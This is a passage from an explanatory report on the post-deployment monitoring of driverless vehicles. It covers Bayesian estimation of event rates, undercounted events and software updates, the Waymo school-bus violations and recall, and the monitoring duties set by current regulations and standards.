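Suppose the safety case predicted one event per million kilometres, and engineers give that prediction the same weight as one million kilometres of driving. The fleet then drives two million kilometres and has six events. The new estimate is (1 + 6)/(1 + 2), or 2.33 events per million kilometres. This is closer to the observed rate of 3 than to the predicted rate of 1 because the fleet supplied two thirds of the total experience.

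The method also gives the uncertainty in the estimate if the prior is a gamma distribution, the usual choice for this calculation. The true rate has a 90 per cent probability of lying between 1.1 and 3.9 events per million kilometres, and a 97 per cent probability of being above the original prediction. An operator who had accepted the risk at one event per million kilometres would have good reason to restrict the service.

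The estimate depends heavily on how much weight the prediction is given. If the engineers had treated their prediction as worth ten million kilometres, the same six events would have raised the estimate only to (10 + 6)/(10 + 2), or 1.33. A company that is confident in its simulator can therefore weight its prediction so heavily that bad results from the road barely change the estimate. The safety case should set the weight, and give the reasons for it, before the data arrives.

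### Missing and clustered events

The calculation assumes that the operator knows about every event. If it learns of only a share q of them, it has to divide the number it knows about by q. If q is one half, the six known events would stand for about twelve, and the estimate would rise from 2.33 to 4.33. When no events are known, the upper limit becomes 3/(qn), so an operator that notices only one event in ten needs ten times the distance to support the same claim.

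The share of events that monitoring misses is hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the events that everyone missed. Comparing two independent sources helps. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes the assistant police chief of the school district in Austin, Texas, who said staff found the violations in video from cameras on the buses, which they checked because of a reported incident in Georgia. The district had learned nothing about Waymo's cars from its bus drivers, so a count based on drivers' reports would have been zero.

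Waymo can search its cars' recordings because it owns the cars. A manufacturer whose customers own the vehicles has less access, which left gaps in Tesla's data on crashes in poor visibility. But even a search of complete recordings can miss events if it relies on the software's own labels. For example, if the software wrongly concluded that a bus had finished loading, a search for "departures while the bus was loading" would not find that departure.

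Events also tend to come in clusters. Seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes on the same day in May, and treating these as seven independent events would overstate how much they show about other roads. If five of the six events in the calculation above happened at one badly marked junction on one evening, the fleet met only two dangerous situations. In that case, k should be closer to two when estimating how often such situations arise, but all six events still count when estimating how many people could be hurt.

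### Evidence about an old version

Monitoring evidence describes the software version that was running when it was collected, and an update replaces that version. After a driverless fleet has covered 50 million kilometres, the operator may know a great deal about the old version. Some of that knowledge applies to the new one, since most of the software is usually the same, but engineers cannot measure how much.

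Engineers can allow for this by reducing the weight of the old evidence. In the result above, prior and data together amounted to seven events in three million kilometres. If engineers decide that a fifth of that evidence still applies after an update, they start again with 1.4 events in 0.6 million kilometres. The estimate is still 2.33 events per million kilometres, but new data now changes it much faster. The table shows the estimate after the updated fleet drives another million kilometres.

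| Events in the next million km | Old evidence at full weight | Old evidence at one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Giving old evidence less weight makes the risk estimate fall faster after a successful repair and rise faster after a new fault, so it is not always the cautious choice. An operator could look better than it was by discounting its record only after bad periods.

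Martínez-Fernández and colleagues also propose adapting models to different surroundings, so that two identical vehicles may run different versions. This might improve each vehicle's performance, but it leaves less evidence about each version. If a fleet runs ten versions in equal numbers and has no events, the upper limit on the event rate is ten times higher for each version alone than for the whole fleet.

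### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the company's school-bus problem to a software update released on 20 August 2025. The cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses, and the update introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Cars with this version sometimes stopped for a school bus and then, because the software classified them as blocking it, drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

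The old feature had been harmless in this situation until the predictions changed. Earlier versions had run without violations, but that was no evidence of how the new version would behave, even though nobody had changed the feature that caused the violations.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own fleet monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The Field Safety Committee decided on an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. Monitoring led engineers to the fault, but 56 days passed between the first known case and the last car's update.

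Outside evidence also came from media reports about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after these reports. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that there had probably been other such incidents, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The number of violations before and after the update is easy to misstate. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo reassured the district about its software in a letter of 5 November. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos ran from 19 August to 14 November, so all 19 violations happened before Waymo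 finished installing the update. The last five could have involved cars that didn't have it yet.

The violations continued after 17 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 in mid-January 2026, five more than in the November letter. In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said "another two or three violations" followed the test.

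These counts are too small to show whether the update helped. Before the update, the district reported about 1.5 violations a week. The period from 17 November to mid-January is a little over eight weeks, and school holidays probably took up about three of them. At the old rate, the remaining weeks would be expected to produce about eight violations, with a 19 per cent chance of five or fewer. The update may well have reduced the rate, but it did not end the violations.

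Part of the explanation may be that the update addressed only one cause. Waymo's recall report attributes 12 citations to the fault, while the district alone had counted 19 violations by then. The gap may reflect some cars passing buses for another reason, but it could also arise because not every violation leads to a citation.

One later case involved a wrong answer from a remote helper. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo car.

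In this case, the car had responded sensibly to uncertainty, but the person who was supposed to resolve it made things worse. Better prediction software would not have prevented this. A safer design might keep the car stopped if the helper answers "yes", and let it move after a "no" only if its own sensors also detect no extended stop arm. The car would sometimes wait behind an ordinary parked bus, but that is a minor drawback outside a school.

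### The dispute over restricting the service

In its November letter, the district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, although it took the same type of measure for freeways in 2026. On 5 December 2025, it announced a voluntary recall covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports Waymo's view that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) adds that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient.

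Waymo's case rests partly on a comparison with human drivers, and its Safety Board looked at how often they illegally pass school buses. The district's transport director puts the number in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, or roughly 190 a week over about 36 school weeks. Waymo's 1.5 a week amounted to about 0.8 per cent of the total.

Waymo's cars did better than average only if they make up more than 0.8 per cent of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one. Waymo may have answered, but without a public figure, outsiders can't check the comparison.

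Even a favourable comparison with human drivers would not settle whether to restrict the cars' hours. A fault shared by thousands of cars can be corrected, or avoided by changing their hours, in a way that the habits of thousands of drivers cannot. But keeping the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day would have moved many passengers into cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability lowers the risk but does not remove it. According to the district's letter, one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

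Another violation followed on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added it to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The query is meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and find the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

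NHTSA states that a majority of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The majority is also weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while later incidents had many more weeks to accumulate. Most of the incidents would still have come after the update even if the weekly rate had fallen by half.

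Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and "received no citations since March". If correct, this is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues one, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Assessing the claim requires the number of encounters since March. With 3,000 encounters and no violations, for example, the upper limit on the violation rate would be one per 1,000 encounters.

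### Legal duties in December 2026

US federal rules focus on crashes and defects. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, with a five-day deadline for the more serious ones. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

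A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anything doesn't trigger the order. NHTSA can still open an investigation and demand the data, as it did in December 2025. A company that doesn't answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. This power gives the agency wide access once it suspects a problem but is less effective for discovering one, which is why the school-bus investigation began with a media report.

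The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic event logging and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers also need a written plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance throughout its life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died.

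Most of this does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those laws, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account. Those requirements include logging but not the post-market monitoring plan.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2027 for machinery in which AI performs a safety function, such as some factory robots. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying that date until August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, makers of such robots had no binding monitoring duty under the Act in December 2026.

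United Nations vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The car must have a recorder that logs events such as emergency manoeuvres and requests for the driver to take over. Manufacturers must also monitor cars in use for safety-relevant incidents, correct the gaps they find, and report critical incidents to the approval authority.

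In January 2026, a UN working party approved broader draft rules for automated driving, which include a safety case and reporting from vehicles in service. It sent the draft to the responsible UN forum for a vote in June. After the UN notifies countries of a new regulation, they have six months to object, so a text adopted in June could not take effect before about January 2027.

### Voluntary standards

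Standards cover much of what these laws leave open, but they are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is the closest to the approach described here. Companies that follow it build a safety case and use safety performance indicators to check its claims after release. The standard does not set thresholds for these indicators, so two companies could both follow it and tolerate very different rates of early departures from school buses.

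ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements the two older automotive standards on malfunctions and insufficient performance. It covers safety work on an AI model from data selection to monitoring in operation. It is therefore more useful than UL 4600 for deciding whether new recordings justify retraining, but less useful for assessing a whole driverless service, including its remote helpers and operating hours.

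The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is for organisations using any kind of AI. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and recommends a plan for monitoring after deployment that includes incident response, recovery and withdrawal from service. It has nothing specific to vehicles, and NIST's later report on monitoring, AI 800-4, found that many of the practical methods were still missing. A taxi operator could use the framework to decide who has the authority to stop the fleet, but would have to work out for itself how many passed buses should lead to a stop.
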